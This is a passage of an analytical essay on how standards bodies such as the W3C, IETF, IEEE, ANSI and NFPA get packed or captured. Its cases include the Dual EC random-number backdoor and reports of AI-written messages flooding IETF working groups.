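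Swire (2013) replied the same day that the group had spent far more time on the DAA's text than on any other proposal, and that consumer advocates had complained about this. The length of the written decision makes his account more convincing. He also wrote that he no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

Some of the DAA's member associations stayed, and the group continued under new chairs. In April 2016 the compliance document reached the stage at which the W3C asks for implementations. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because, according to its closing notice, "adoption has not proceeded". W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) is now a Working Group Note, which lacks the standing of a W3C standard.

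Coordinated volume explains the tracking standard's delay better than its failure, because websites could have ignored even a standard finished on time. But a standard published in 2012 would have had a much better chance than one published in 2016, because the pressure to comply was strongest in 2012. The White House, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission were all publicly backing the idea then, and the advertisers had promised to honour browser signals within nine months.

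### Petitions against copy protection

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) connects a web page to digital rights management (DRM) software in the browser, which decrypts protected video. The W3C took on EME in 2013. Netflix and the film industry wanted it, and the film studios' association joined the W3C during the dispute, as Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) describes.

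The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, filed a Formal Objection, then offered to stop opposing EME if the companies involved promised not to use DRM laws against people who bypassed the protection for legitimate reasons, such as security research or making video accessible to disabled people. The W3C never adopted the proposal.

Opposition outside the W3C was broad. The Free Software Foundation campaigned against EME, and the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups, wrote an open letter to Berners-Lee. *Endorsements for JNC's Open letter objecting to acceptance of Encrypted Media Extensions*, which Bollow (2017) sent him two weeks later, listed 25 organisations and 189 individuals who supported the letter. This mobilisation was legitimate, but the signatures did not count as votes in the W3C.

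On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee approved EME. He argued that it was better for users' security, privacy and accessibility than the alternatives outside the web, according to InfoQ (2017). His answer to critics did not address what would happen if a film company sued a researcher. EFF appealed, arguing that the W3C had never asked its members about the covenant.

Mercier (2017) announced that more than 5% of members supported the request for an appeal. The W3C then held the appeal, which the EFF's Cory Doctorow called the first in the organisation's history. The W3C reported that 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained.

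EME received 58.4% of all votes, or 65.5% excluding abstentions. The same result would have failed at ISO, narrowly missing the two-thirds needed for approval and exceeding the limit of a quarter on negative votes. It would also have clearly missed 3GPP's 71% threshold. At the W3C, 26 supporters would have had to change sides to overturn the decision.

The EFF resigned the day the W3C published the standard. Its complaint about the process has merit, because members could only approve or reject EME as it stood. Some who wanted both EME and the covenant may have voted yes reluctantly. The ballot was also secret, so outsiders cannot recount it without the latecomers' votes, as they could in Sweden. But there is no sign of a rush to join like the one in Sweden, and one new film association had only one vote. FSF's *W3C sells out the Web with EME* instead accuses the W3C of courting the companies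 that wanted DRM and becoming dependent on their money, which would be closer to capture than to packing.

In both cases, the companies that would have to use the standard got most of what they wanted. Most websites would not honour Do Not Track, and a bloc inside the group helped to delay the standard until it hardly mattered. Browser makers and streaming services were ready to use EME, and a large public campaign failed to stop it. Membership gave the advertisers a way to slow the work down that the people who signed the letter against EME did not have.

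### How the Council has ruled

The Council replaced a system that relied heavily on one man's reputation. W3C (2023) explained that it had decided against letting staff rule on objections, because they might favour whoever funded the organisation, and against a vote of all members, because that would turn every objection into "a political campaign". The Council draws its members from the W3C's two oversight boards, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, whose members are mostly elected. Council members deliberate in private and vote only if they cannot agree. If two of them share an employer and vote the same way, their votes count as one.

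W3C's index listed ten completed cases by July 2026, not counting five earlier trials. The Council overruled the objectors in five cases. It upheld one objection, which opposed a plan to declare obsolete a standard for making phones vibrate. Three cases ended through the short, unanimous route, and the Council handed one to the W3C's chief executive. The table shows how long some recent objections took.

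| What the objection concerned | Objection published | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Principles | September 2024 | May 2025 | Overruled |
| Privacy Principles, revised text | April 2025 | May 2025 | Overruled |
| Vision for W3C | May 2025 | By August 2025 | Overruled by the short route |
| Digital Credentials | February 2026 | June 2026 | Overruled |

The first of these continued the argument over tracking. A member representing publishers wanted the Privacy Principles to recognise that advertising pays for journalism and relies on some user data. W3C (2024) found that an earlier ruling on a privacy group's charter had already settled the core of the objection. Another member mostly referred to submissions already in an open Formal Objection. Le Hégaret (2025) announced the Council's decision eight months after the W3C published the objection.

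The Digital Credentials case was about whether a W3C specification could require readers to consult a paid ISO standard. The objector, quoted by Le Hégaret (2026), saw the W3C's work as a rare chance to press for free access and did not want to give it up in the hope that ISO would open the document later. The objection was a reasonable use of the procedure, even though the W3C decided to keep the reference (W3C, 2026).

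### Are Formal Objections a means of delay?

Objections cause delay because a working group must deal with those made to its specification before asking to advance it. Large companies also raise them. Mozilla, Apple and Google all objected to the charter of a group working on video subtitles, though Google withdrew its objection after the group found a solution (W3C, 2023).

But ten completed cases in about three years do not amount to flooding, even if staff settled others before they reached a Council. Filing many objections to the same decision also achieves little. If Latchwell's forty salespeople all objected to one decision about door locks, a single Council would hear them together. Latchwell would do better to object to the charter, then to the draft and then to its revision, since each decision can have its own Council.

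W3C's guide to Formal Objections puts the burden of persuasion on the objector. Someone who writes only that a decision is "bad for privacy" should not expect the Council to find the evidence. This is similar to Resnick's test for recruits at the IETF. It saves work for the Council, which the guide warns could otherwise become overloaded, but it also favours members who can pay someone to prepare a case.

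In W3C's *Minutes* (2025), a participant in the group that writes the rules called the Council process "expensive". The group was discussing what should happen when staff refuse to start work on a charter, and considered requiring the support of five members so that one person could not derail the staff.

A more serious weakness is that the Council sometimes judges its own members' work. For example, the Technical Architecture Group had endorsed the Privacy Principles, and its members were potential members of the Council that ruled on them. Under the 2023 rules, potential members can vote to dismiss individuals with a conflict of interest, but they aren't expected to dismiss a whole board. An objector can appeal to W3C's members, as the EFF did. But in 2025 W3C raised the threshold for appeals with a low turnout, so a small bloc will now find it harder to overturn a decision when most members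 don't vote.

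## Can law and membership rules stop committee packing?

The companies that filled Sweden's committee before the OOXML vote broke no rule. Steel companies in the United States did much the same thing in 1980, also within the rules, and a jury later awarded $3.8 million to the competitor they had outvoted.

### The steel companies' 230 recruits

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which all but six states had adopted by the 1980s, some with changes. In 1978 a company called Carlon asked NFPA to add plastic tubing for electrical wiring to the code. The tubing competed with steel conduit. NFPA's expert panel first rejected it and then approved it, but members still had to confirm the decision at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

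Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 new members and paid their dues and expenses. Allied's own lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court, at oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), that the recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Other steel companies brought the total to 230 recruits. According to *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment* (Calkins, 1988), the organisers ran the meeting like a political convention, with walkie-talkies. The tubing lost by 394 votes to 390.

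NFPA had 31,500 members at the time, and only about 2.5% of them voted, so 230 recruits, equal to less than 1% of the membership, could decide the result. If all 230 voted against the tubing, 70% of the other voters favoured it (390 to 164).

The steel companies may still have been right about the danger. There was scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire, and according to Justice Scalia the jury found that the companies believed it. The companies also conceded that they wanted to keep out a competitor. NFPA's directors later refused to add the tubing through an interim amendment, partly because they doubted its safety. The code eventually allowed the tubing in buildings of up to three storeys, and NFPA dropped that limit in 1987.

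### What the Supreme Court decided

Carlon's side sued in October 1981. The jury found that the packing had "subverted" NFPA's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, even though it complied with NFPA's rules. US antitrust law triples damages, which brought the award to $11.4 million.

The trial judge set the verdict aside under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects companies that jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. Allied argued that influencing NFPA amounted to lobbying legislatures because so many states copied the code into law. An appeals court disagreed and restored the award, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1988.

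As Calkins explains, the Court distinguished the harm a law causes from the harm a private decision causes. Carlon had won damages only for sales it lost because the code left out its product, not for the effect of any state's law. A company that causes harm through a private decision is immune only if the harm is "incidental" to a valid attempt to influence the government, which depends on the "context and nature" of what the company did. The Court limited its ruling to cases where a party with a financial interest exercises decision-making authority in a private association of market participants.

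Two dissenting justices complained that "context and nature" set no workable boundary, and they worried about the more than 400 private organisations that write model codes.

The ruling leaves a lot of room for organised persuasion. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, from an earlier stage of the case, accepted that companies may generally present accurate technical information about a competitor's product. Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, went further at the Supreme Court hearing and said he had no objection to competitors publishing a joint pamphlet. Scalia asked whether the steel companies could have phoned all their friends who were already members and urged them to attend, and Yerman thought this would probably have been lawful too.

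Chief Justice Rehnquist then asked where the cutoff was. Yerman replied that there would have been no lawsuit if Allied had brought ten people when it normally brought five. These were a lawyer's concessions and do not bind any court, but they show how much depends on a jury's sense of what is normal in an organisation. A company like Latchwell, the lock maker, would take a serious risk if it paid for forty salespeople to join and vote. Persuading forty dealers to join at their own expense would be much safer, because the dealers would have their own reasons to vote.

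The ruling is also less useful in standards bodies that don't vote, such as the IETF. People who send a hundred emails to an IETF mailing list have no decision-making authority, although they may still mislead the chair. The ruling also came eight years after the Boston meeting, when Carlon's tubing was already in the code. The threat of triple damages probably deters some companies, but paying damages doesn't reverse a committee's decision.

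### One-third of the seats

The Court suggested that a body whose voters have no financial stake might be treated differently, such as an association of fire chiefs that lets only public officials vote. Few technical committees could work that way, because most of the people who understand a product work for companies that make or buy it. A balance rule allows voters to have a stake but is meant to keep any one interest from dominating.

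The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, requires them to sort committee members into interest categories. Under the January 2025 edition of its requirements, they should consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest (ANSI, 2025). For safety standards, no category may usually make up more than one-third of the members. For other standards, no category may hold a majority.

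Suppose the door lock committee has 30 seats, ten for each category, and needs two-thirds of the votes cast to approve a draft, the threshold in ANSI's example of a voting rule. Latchwell and nine companies that license its pairing method take all ten producer seats. If everyone votes, they need ten more votes to approve their own draft, and they cannot block a rival draft that all 20 other members support, because 20 votes is exactly two-thirds.

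The blocking limit is fragile, though. If just one of the other members abstains, the rival draft gets 19 votes out of 29, or 65.5%, and fails. One hidden ally among the users would have the same effect. With ten hidden allies, Latchwell could pass its own draft:

| Declared category | Seats | Seats that vote with Latchwell |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 10 | 10 |
| Users | 10 | 4, held by property companies that Latchwell owns |
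| General interest | 10 | 6, held by consultants whom Latchwell pays |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

The committee still looks balanced. ANSI's requirements class the consultants by the interests of their employer or sponsor, so honest disclosure would put all six with the producers and push that group over the one-third limit. The property companies are harder to deal with because they do buy locks, and a secretary could reasonably class them as users without asking who owns them.

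The limit can also keep out the honest producers it should protect. If Latchwell's partners fill the ten seats first, a competing lock maker may have to wait for one.

ANSI's numerical limits are also less strict than they appear. ANSI calls them the historical criteria for balance and can approve a different formula. A committee that fails to meet them must try to recruit more widely, but the requirements do not require it to stop work. Nobody has to test whether one interest dominated the process unless an affected party complains in writing. AARST (2026), a US association that writes radon standards, similarly states in its procedures that no category "should" exceed one-third.

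Even a strict one-third limit might not have saved Carlon. The 230 recruits cast about 29% of the votes in Boston. They won because the other members were divided, which a limit on one bloc's size does not prevent.

ANSI's other main protection is a duty to answer objections. The committee must try to resolve each objection to the draft and explain its decision to the objector in writing. It must also show unresolved objections to all its members, who can then change their votes. If an engineer warned the lock committee about the replay attack, Latchwell could still approve the draft with its twenty votes, but it could not keep the warning from the other ten members. Those hearing an appeal could then examine whether the committee had given the issue due process. The duty also makes a committee easier to flood, because it must respond to every objection.

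### The consultants in IEEE 802.20

Hidden allies were central to a dispute at the IEEE, the engineers' association whose 802 committee writes the Wi-Fi standards. The committee's 802.20 working group was developing a standard for mobile broadband. Its members voted as individuals and earned their votes by taking part in meetings.

Qualcomm had bought Flarion, whose technology was a candidate for the standard, and wanted the standard finished by the end of 2006. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* reported an estimate that Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the group's votes. Members from Intel and Motorola appealed, alleging that several consultants were improperly voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. An analyst quoted in Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* said the group's chair had acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant.

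In May 2006, the chair of the IEEE's standards board wrote to the participants that the organisation was concerned about "materially incomplete" disclosures of their true affiliations, and that the group had "become dominated" (Mills, 2006). He named no company and described these as concerns, not formal findings.

The board suspended the group on 8 June. *Status of 802.20* (Mills, 2006) gives two main reasons: the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and a preliminary investigation had revealed a lack of transparency and possible dominance. The board also froze everyone's membership, so nobody could gain or lose a vote while it investigated.

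In September the board decided to replace all the group's officers, as Government Technology reported. It then asked members of the 802 committee who had no conflict of interest to supervise the group. The IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) required them to watch for anyone who tried to dominate the group to get a standard approved and for anyone who deliberately blocked one. Watching for obstruction was important because a suspension helps whoever wants delay. 802.20 would have competed with Mobile WiMAX, so some of the companies complaining about Qualcomm may have been happy to see the work stop.

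The new disclosure rule was unusually strict. IEEE (2006) told members to submit a form by 1 November stating their affiliations. A consultant whose contract required secrecy had to get a waiver from the client or lose the right to vote. The IEEE would treat an incomplete form as false and misleading. Ho Sang (2006) attached the statements to the November minutes, *Meeting Minutes of the 802.20 Session #21*, where other members could check them.

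Disclosure alone did not change how much each person's vote counted. O'Reilly's *IEEE 802.20 Mobile-Fi* reports that on 17 July 2007 the 802 committee approved a further change, which gave each organisation in the group one vote, however many people it sent.

Giving each organisation one vote works well against a company that sends thirty employees and consultants, provided the consultants disclose whom they represent. It would not have helped in Sweden, where the newcomers were separate companies that each already had a vote.

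### Reserving votes for national bodies

The EU has gone further by taking some votes away from companies. When the European Commission wants a standard to support a law, it sends a request to one of three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC or ETSI. Since July 2023, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* has let only national standards bodies decide whether to accept such a request, which new projects to start in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

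According to the regulation's recitals, as published by the Council of the European Union, decisions on these standards should reflect the EU's interests and values as well as the public interest. National bodies consult a range of people in their own countries, and the recital reproduced by EU Monitor calls them "best placed" to take those interests into account. The argument is reasonable because writing a standard that helps products comply with the law is partly legislative work.

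The change matters most at ETSI, the telecommunications body through which many companies join 3GPP, because its company members can vote. CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, but only national members from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) may take these decisions (CEN and CENELEC, 2023). This excludes Britain's standards body, even though it is a member of both organisations.

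One objection is that companies will now seek influence elsewhere. Their engineers can still write the drafts, which the rule covers much less than the decisions made before and after drafting. Companies can also join national committees like Sweden's, where few people outside the country will notice what happens.

The objection is sound, but the rule still makes packing more difficult. A company that could once cast its own vote at ETSI now has to convince national bodies in many countries, some of which require newcomers to take part in the work before voting. This is harder than adding an affiliate, though a multinational with offices across Europe can do it more easily than a small company can. The rule also applies to the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, where its effect will depend heavily on who sits on the national committees.

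### Which rules work before the vote?

A secretary can enforce some rules with only a list of names, dates and affiliations. In a few minutes, the secretary can check whether a member joined at least 30 days ago, whether an organisation has already voted, whether a vote comes from a national body, or whether a corporate group has exceeded 3GPP's cap on its votes. These rules take effect before any damage occurs, but a packer can see exactly how to comply with them, so Allied, for example, needed only to sign up its recruits 30 days early.

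Rules on balance and dominance both require some investigation, because somebody has to decide what a member's real interest is. At ANSI the investigation starts with a complaint, and at the IEEE it began in earnest only after the working group had become almost unmanageable. An investigator can find a consultant whom a simple count would miss, but may need access to private contracts.

Lawsuits, annulled votes and suspensions come after the damage. They can punish those who packed a committee or stop a bad decision from taking effect, but the delay also hurts members who did nothing wrong.

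Compulsory disclosure is probably the best addition to all of these, because it replaces much of the investigation with counting. If every member must name the organisation that pays for their participation before they can vote, a secretary can see that six "independent" consultants have the same client. Honest members only have to fill in a form. Proving that somebody lied on the form is also much easier than proving that they intended to dominate a committee.

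Disclosure rules are least effective against allies who are open about their affiliations. Carlon's opponents included real employees of steel companies, and many of the Swedish newcomers were openly Microsoft partners. Requiring people to take part in several meetings before voting works better against such allies, since few people recruited for one ballot will stay that long. But this rule would also prevent a safety researcher who discovers a serious flaw a month before the vote from voting, so a committee that adopts it should still let newcomers speak and be required to respond to them.

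## Can a standards body be captured without any flood?

Waiting periods and disclosure rules do little about a company that pays the same few engineers to take part for ten years. The engineers will follow every rule and write many of the drafts, and one of them may well become chair. This kind of capture causes no surge, so the evidence for it is in who attends, who leads and how long decisions take.

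### Why a few companies organise more easily than many users

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A person acting alone will pay for something that benefits a whole group only if their share of the benefit exceeds the full cost. A small group with large stakes often has at least one such member. A large group where each member would gain only a little may have none, and each member is tempted to let the others pay.

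Suppose Latchwell would earn $10 million if the standard adopted its pairing method, while five million households would each pay $4 more for their locks, or $20 million in total. Three years of committee work costs $300,000. Latchwell will pay that, but no household will spend $300,000 to save $4. A campaign would need the full $4 from 75,000 households, each of which would benefit just as much if others paid instead.

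Olson's argument fits the Do Not Track dispute well, since the advertisers could easily outspend the privacy advocates. It may also apply within an industry. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) expect mid-sized companies to leave leadership to the largest ones, because the two groups' interests often overlap.

The argument fits less well where companies with large stakes want different things, as they did over 5G codes. Some engineers also take part for the reputation or because they enjoy the work, and Olson allowed for such rewards, which go only to those who contribute. Where a chair looks for unanswered objections, the households need only one competent person to notice the flaw, raise it, and stay until somebody answers.

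### Did commercial interest slow the IETF?

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe measured what happened as companies moved into the IETF, using 2,601 drafts submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, he calculated the share of email domains on the group's mailing list over the previous year that ended in .com, .net or a foreign equivalent.

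Groups with many companies might have had harder problems to solve. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF published without endorsing. These documents go through the same process, often in the same group, but give companies less to fight over. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation delayed a standard by 7.8 days relative to the comparison documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies a delay of nearly eight months.

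The size of the effect is uncertain. It fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same group, and rose to 12.3 days with a method that accounted for authors moving a controversial draft off the standards track. The comparison also assumes that nobody fights over unendorsed documents, yet the ML-KEM draft was unendorsed and went through three working group last calls. If such fights were already common in the 1990s, the true effect was larger than Simcoe's estimate.

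These delays are evidence of rivalry and, to some extent, against capture. In Simcoe's model, companies hold out because each would profit from its own design and cannot cheaply compensate the others. A company that controlled a group would face little resistance, and Simcoe expects a committee with one much stronger member to settle quickly.

Delay can still help the best-funded participants. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes consensus as a war of attrition. Waiting can favour good proposals if their proposers hold out longest, but a salaried delegate may hold out because somebody pays them to. The paper finds that an immediate random choice can sometimes work better than waiting.

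Perkins (2024) reports in *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* that the median IETF document took 469 days from first draft to publication in 2001 and 1,170 days in 2022. The IETF meets three times a year, and one critic estimates that sending an employee from a smaller company costs about 10,000 Australian dollars per meeting, including wages. At that rate, following the median document in person would have cost about 39,000 dollars at the 2001 pace and 96,000 at the 2022 pace. The mailing list is free, but at the 2022 pace an unpaid expert would have to read it for more than three years to follow the median document.

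### Who attends and who leads

Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF and identified who chaired each working group. The table covers 2014 to 2017. The top five companies are Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, which had the most attendance across both bodies.

| Employer | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
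| One of the top five companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| One of the top 20 organisations | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Any company | 86% | 97% | 52% | 73% |

Large companies hold more than their share of chair positions, but their employees also tend to be more experienced. To separate the two effects, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each newly appointed chair with others who had attended in the previous year. Experience and expertise mattered most for appointment. IETF chairs had written 12 published documents on average, compared with two for attendees. Working for one of the top five companies still improved a person's chances at the IETF after the study accounted for experience, but it had no clear effect at 3GPP.

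This is awkward for the IETF, which asks people to participate as individuals. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's attention to balance may do more than the IETF's openness to get people appointed on merit. This is plausible, but the 3GPP analysis covers only 110 appointments, compared with 585 at the IETF, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also acknowledge that companies can give an engineer experience by paying for years of attendance. Baron's research centre has received money from Qualcomm, one of the top five, and from Intel.

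*Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) found, using data from July 2024, that 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of the representatives in the W3C groups reserved for members and invited experts. Google had the most representatives across all groups, with 693. Google's representatives share a single vote, but they can follow many groups at once and make a position look widely supported. Participation was less concentrated in groups open to anyone, which suggests that the membership fee may contribute to the concentration.

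On the IETF's mailing lists, too, the best-connected 10% of participants send 60% of the emails, and Perkins reports that a few organisations employ a growing share of the most prolific authors. An active core is normal in volunteer work and doesn't amount to capture, but it lets a patient sponsor gain a lot of influence by employing a few well-chosen people.

### How a suspected back door became a standard

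Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody else can predict. Dual EC, a generator that the NSA supplied, produces its numbers from a secret number *s* and two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it outputs most of the bits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, then uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

Normally, nobody can work backwards from *sQ* to *s*. However, whoever chose the points may know a number *d* for which *P = dQ*. That person can multiply the output point by *d*:

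*d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP*

This reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, but an attacker can recover them in at most 65,536 guesses.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the generator entered the standards. Bernstein and Lange later opposed the ML-KEM draft and are hardly neutral about the NSA, but the paper quotes many of the original documents. In 2003 an ISO/IEC committee had a draft on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved it, and most of the more than 150 comments were minor corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC, and the standard published in 2005 included the generator.

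So one comment outweighed 19 approvals. According to an NSA memo, quoted from the *New York Times* in Techdirt's *Details Reveal Crypto Standard Controlled By NSA; And How Canada Helped*, the NSA did some "behind-the-scenes finessing" with the head of the Canadian delegation and eventually "became the sole editor".

NIST was preparing its own version. John Kelsey, one of that version's two named authors, marked the mathematics in a draft as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys". In October 2004 he asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it and that he was not allowed to discuss that method publicly.

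Other people found the danger before NIST published its standard in June 2006. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom knew by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the US committee working on the generator. Certicom applied for patents on both using the back door and avoiding it. Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* says the NSA had been informed by 2005. Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft researcher, did warn the committee that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points securely and that it wanted existing devices to qualify for government certification. NIST then told users how to generate their own points but advised against it, and its certification rules accepted only the original points.

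Public comment failed too. NIST allowed six and a half weeks, and a paper showing measurable bias in the output arrived after the deadline. NIST left the bias in, although it acted on at least two other late comments. Running code did not help, because the generator works normally whether or not anyone knows *d*. Certification was no better, since a certified version of the OpenSSL library contained a copy of Dual EC that failed its own self-test every time.

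In August 2007, two independent researchers, Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow, described the possible back door at a public conference, and cryptographers largely dismissed the generator. NIST kept it, arguing that it had no evidence anybody held the secret number. The security company RSA used it by default in one of its products, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do so. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that NIST "strongly" advised against Dual EC only in September 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

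Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA holds *d*. Researchers substituted points whose secret they knew and showed that the attack works, breaking a connection that used one version of RSA's library in under three seconds on a small cluster. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rules.

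Salz (2025) argues in *NSA up to their old tricks* that NIST had to follow the NSA's cryptographic advice when it standardized Dual EC, whereas its post-quantum standards came from an open international competition. This difference is a good reason not to assume that ML-KEM is another Dual EC. The ISO experts who later stopped Simon and Speck had learned from Dual EC.

### Should the people who build the systems decide?

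Companies that build a system usually know the most about it, and a standard they refuse to implement achieves little. Baron and Kanevskaia note that giving large companies leadership posts encourages them to contribute and makes adoption more likely. Employees of large companies are also more likely to have time to do these jobs properly.

The early history of the internet supports part of this defence. In the 1980s, governments and large vendors backed OSI, a family of network standards that ISO helped to write before working implementations existed. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how reconciling competing interests made OSI so complex that it was hard to get products to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI were coordinating by email sent over the rival TCP/IP protocols, which engineers had tested in use.

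But public money had paid for much of TCP/IP, so this is a better argument for listening to builders than for letting companies dominate. The builders also gave security little priority, designing for a small community of trusted colleagues. In 1988 a single self-replicating program disabled more than 6,000 computers.

Peter Gutmann, a University of Auckland researcher who has written TLS standards, describes the IETF as "captured by large business interests and professional meeting-goers" in the abstract of his October 2025 talk, *The Anatomy of a Broken Standards Body*. In the slides, titled *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, Gutmann, who also estimated the cost of attending, argues that the important decisions happen at meetings and that employers with enough money can fill the room. He adds that area directors need either private wealth or an employer willing to fund what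 is nearly a full-time job.

Gutmann's best example is that when someone asked the TLS mailing list whether any recent contributors worked on embedded or industrial systems, nobody answered in two weeks. He says such people left because web companies ignored them. The silence is consistent with his account, but it doesn't show why they left, and some may never have joined.

Much of the rest consists of Gutmann's own disputes with officials. When one objected to a nearly finished document, he waited about a year for the official's term to end and resubmitted it, and it passed without comment. This supports his complaint that decisions are arbitrary, but it also shows that an individual can outlast an official. He reports that ten companies employed 35% of IETF document authors, which is substantial, though a few companies dominate contributions to 3GPP even more.

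Gutmann would move all work to mailing lists, require officials to disclose in a standard who paid them to write it, and give each active organisation one vote. He concedes that disclosure has failed before. In 2008 an NSA employee and the chair of the TLS group proposed an extension that would have made Dual EC easier to exploit. The draft acknowledged support from the US Department of Defense, yet it met little scepticism. The chair later said he had only limited insight into the extension's purpose. Using only mailing lists would save travel costs, but it would concentrate decisions in the place that is easiest to flood with messages.

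There is less evidence on civil society than on companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that small companies, Indigenous communities and countries in the Global Majority, roughly those outside the rich West, remain underrepresented in standards work, and recommends funding from governments or industry. In Simcoe's data, standards by academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because such authors have less to trade in a compromise. The gap was less certain when he compared documents from the same group. None of this measures how often a missing participant would have changed a standard, but Dual EC suggests that even a few independent academics can matter.

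### Does resisting crowds entrench insiders?

The ML-KEM chairs gave separate weight to established participants and recognised experts, which protects a decision from recruits. To see how this weighting affects a patient company's influence, suppose the lock group has 20 regulars, eight of whom work for Latchwell, and 100 strangers write in.

| Whom the chair counts | Latchwell's people | Total | Latchwell's share |
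|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 120 | 6.7% |
| Regulars only | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Regulars, with each employer counted once | 1 | 13 | 7.7% |

The last row assumes that the other 12 regulars all have different employers. Ignoring the strangers multiplies Latchwell's share by six, and counting employers undoes nearly all of that increase. As in IEEE 802.20, counting employers works only if consultants disclose their clients.

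Insiders gain an advantage even without such a filter, because busy people use names to decide what to read. The IETF once replaced authors' names with "et al." in some announcements of new drafts when submissions were unusually high. *Status, Quality, and Attention* used this as a natural experiment and found that names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. The effect disappeared for drafts that had passed an initial screening. A flood can therefore strengthen insiders even if it fails, because it can make readers rely more on reputation.

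Dual EC shows the danger of relying on reputation alone. NIST trusted the NSA partly because the NSA's mathematicians knew more than NIST's own editor. But the Microsoft employees who exposed the back door were also experts, so giving more weight to experts would not have helped NIST decide whom to believe. NIST needed to insist on a public explanation of where *Q* came from, no matter who asked for one.

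## What changes when AI can write the contributions?

Latchwell's salespeople were easy to expose because most of them had nothing to add when the chair asked for reasons. AI can now write a different reason for each of them, and a polite reply to any follow-up question. Latchwell may not need the salespeople at all, since one employee could produce all the messages in an afternoon.

### When reading takes longer than writing

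A careful one-page objection might take an engineer an hour to write and a reviewer five minutes to read. At that rate, wasting an hour of the reviewer's time takes twelve hours of writing. This difference gave open mailing lists some protection, though no standards body made it a rule.

Now suppose Latchwell spends ten minutes instructing an AI system to write 1,000 plausible messages. At five minutes per message, a reviewer needs about 83 hours to read them, more than the 80 working hours in a two-week last call. Each minute Latchwell spends takes up more than eight hours of the reviewer's time. If thirty regulars on the list read every message, they spend about 2,500 hours in total.

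On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general discussion list about AI "slop" in a couple of his working groups. He described poorly thought-out emails, followed by oddly polite ones that admitted the mistakes or denied them. He suspected that people were feeding working group discussions to an AI system and pasting its answers back, and he warned that this would burn out the experts who reply by hand. Kathleen Moriarty replied that she tells her students she cannot be the first person to read their assignments, because AI-written ones usually take longer to read than to produce.

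### A "volumetric attack" on working groups

Three days later, Job Snijders wrote that working groups were receiving AI-generated drafts and then AI-generated reviews of those drafts, apparently from different people. He warned that such text "easily turns into a volumetric attack" on a working group. Network engineers call an attack volumetric when it overwhelms a system with traffic. By July the complaint had become more common. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, his slides for the IETF meeting in Vienna, Nottingham wrote that AI-generated drafts were flooding groups and that some participants appeared to be partly or fully autonomous bots.

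None of the three gave figures, so the size of the problem is uncertain, and there is little sign of coordination. John Levine suspected that many of the senders think they are doing nothing wrong. But a group that already struggles with careless individuals would probably cope much worse with an organised campaign.

Rob Wilton defended the use of AI in the same thread. He had recently submitted a draft written mostly by AI, which he had reviewed and improved, and he had told his reviewers about the AI's role. He thought the draft was probably much better than his own first attempt would have been. He argued that a respected participant who sent rubbish would soon lose that respect, but Snijders replied that there are "zero consequences" after that.

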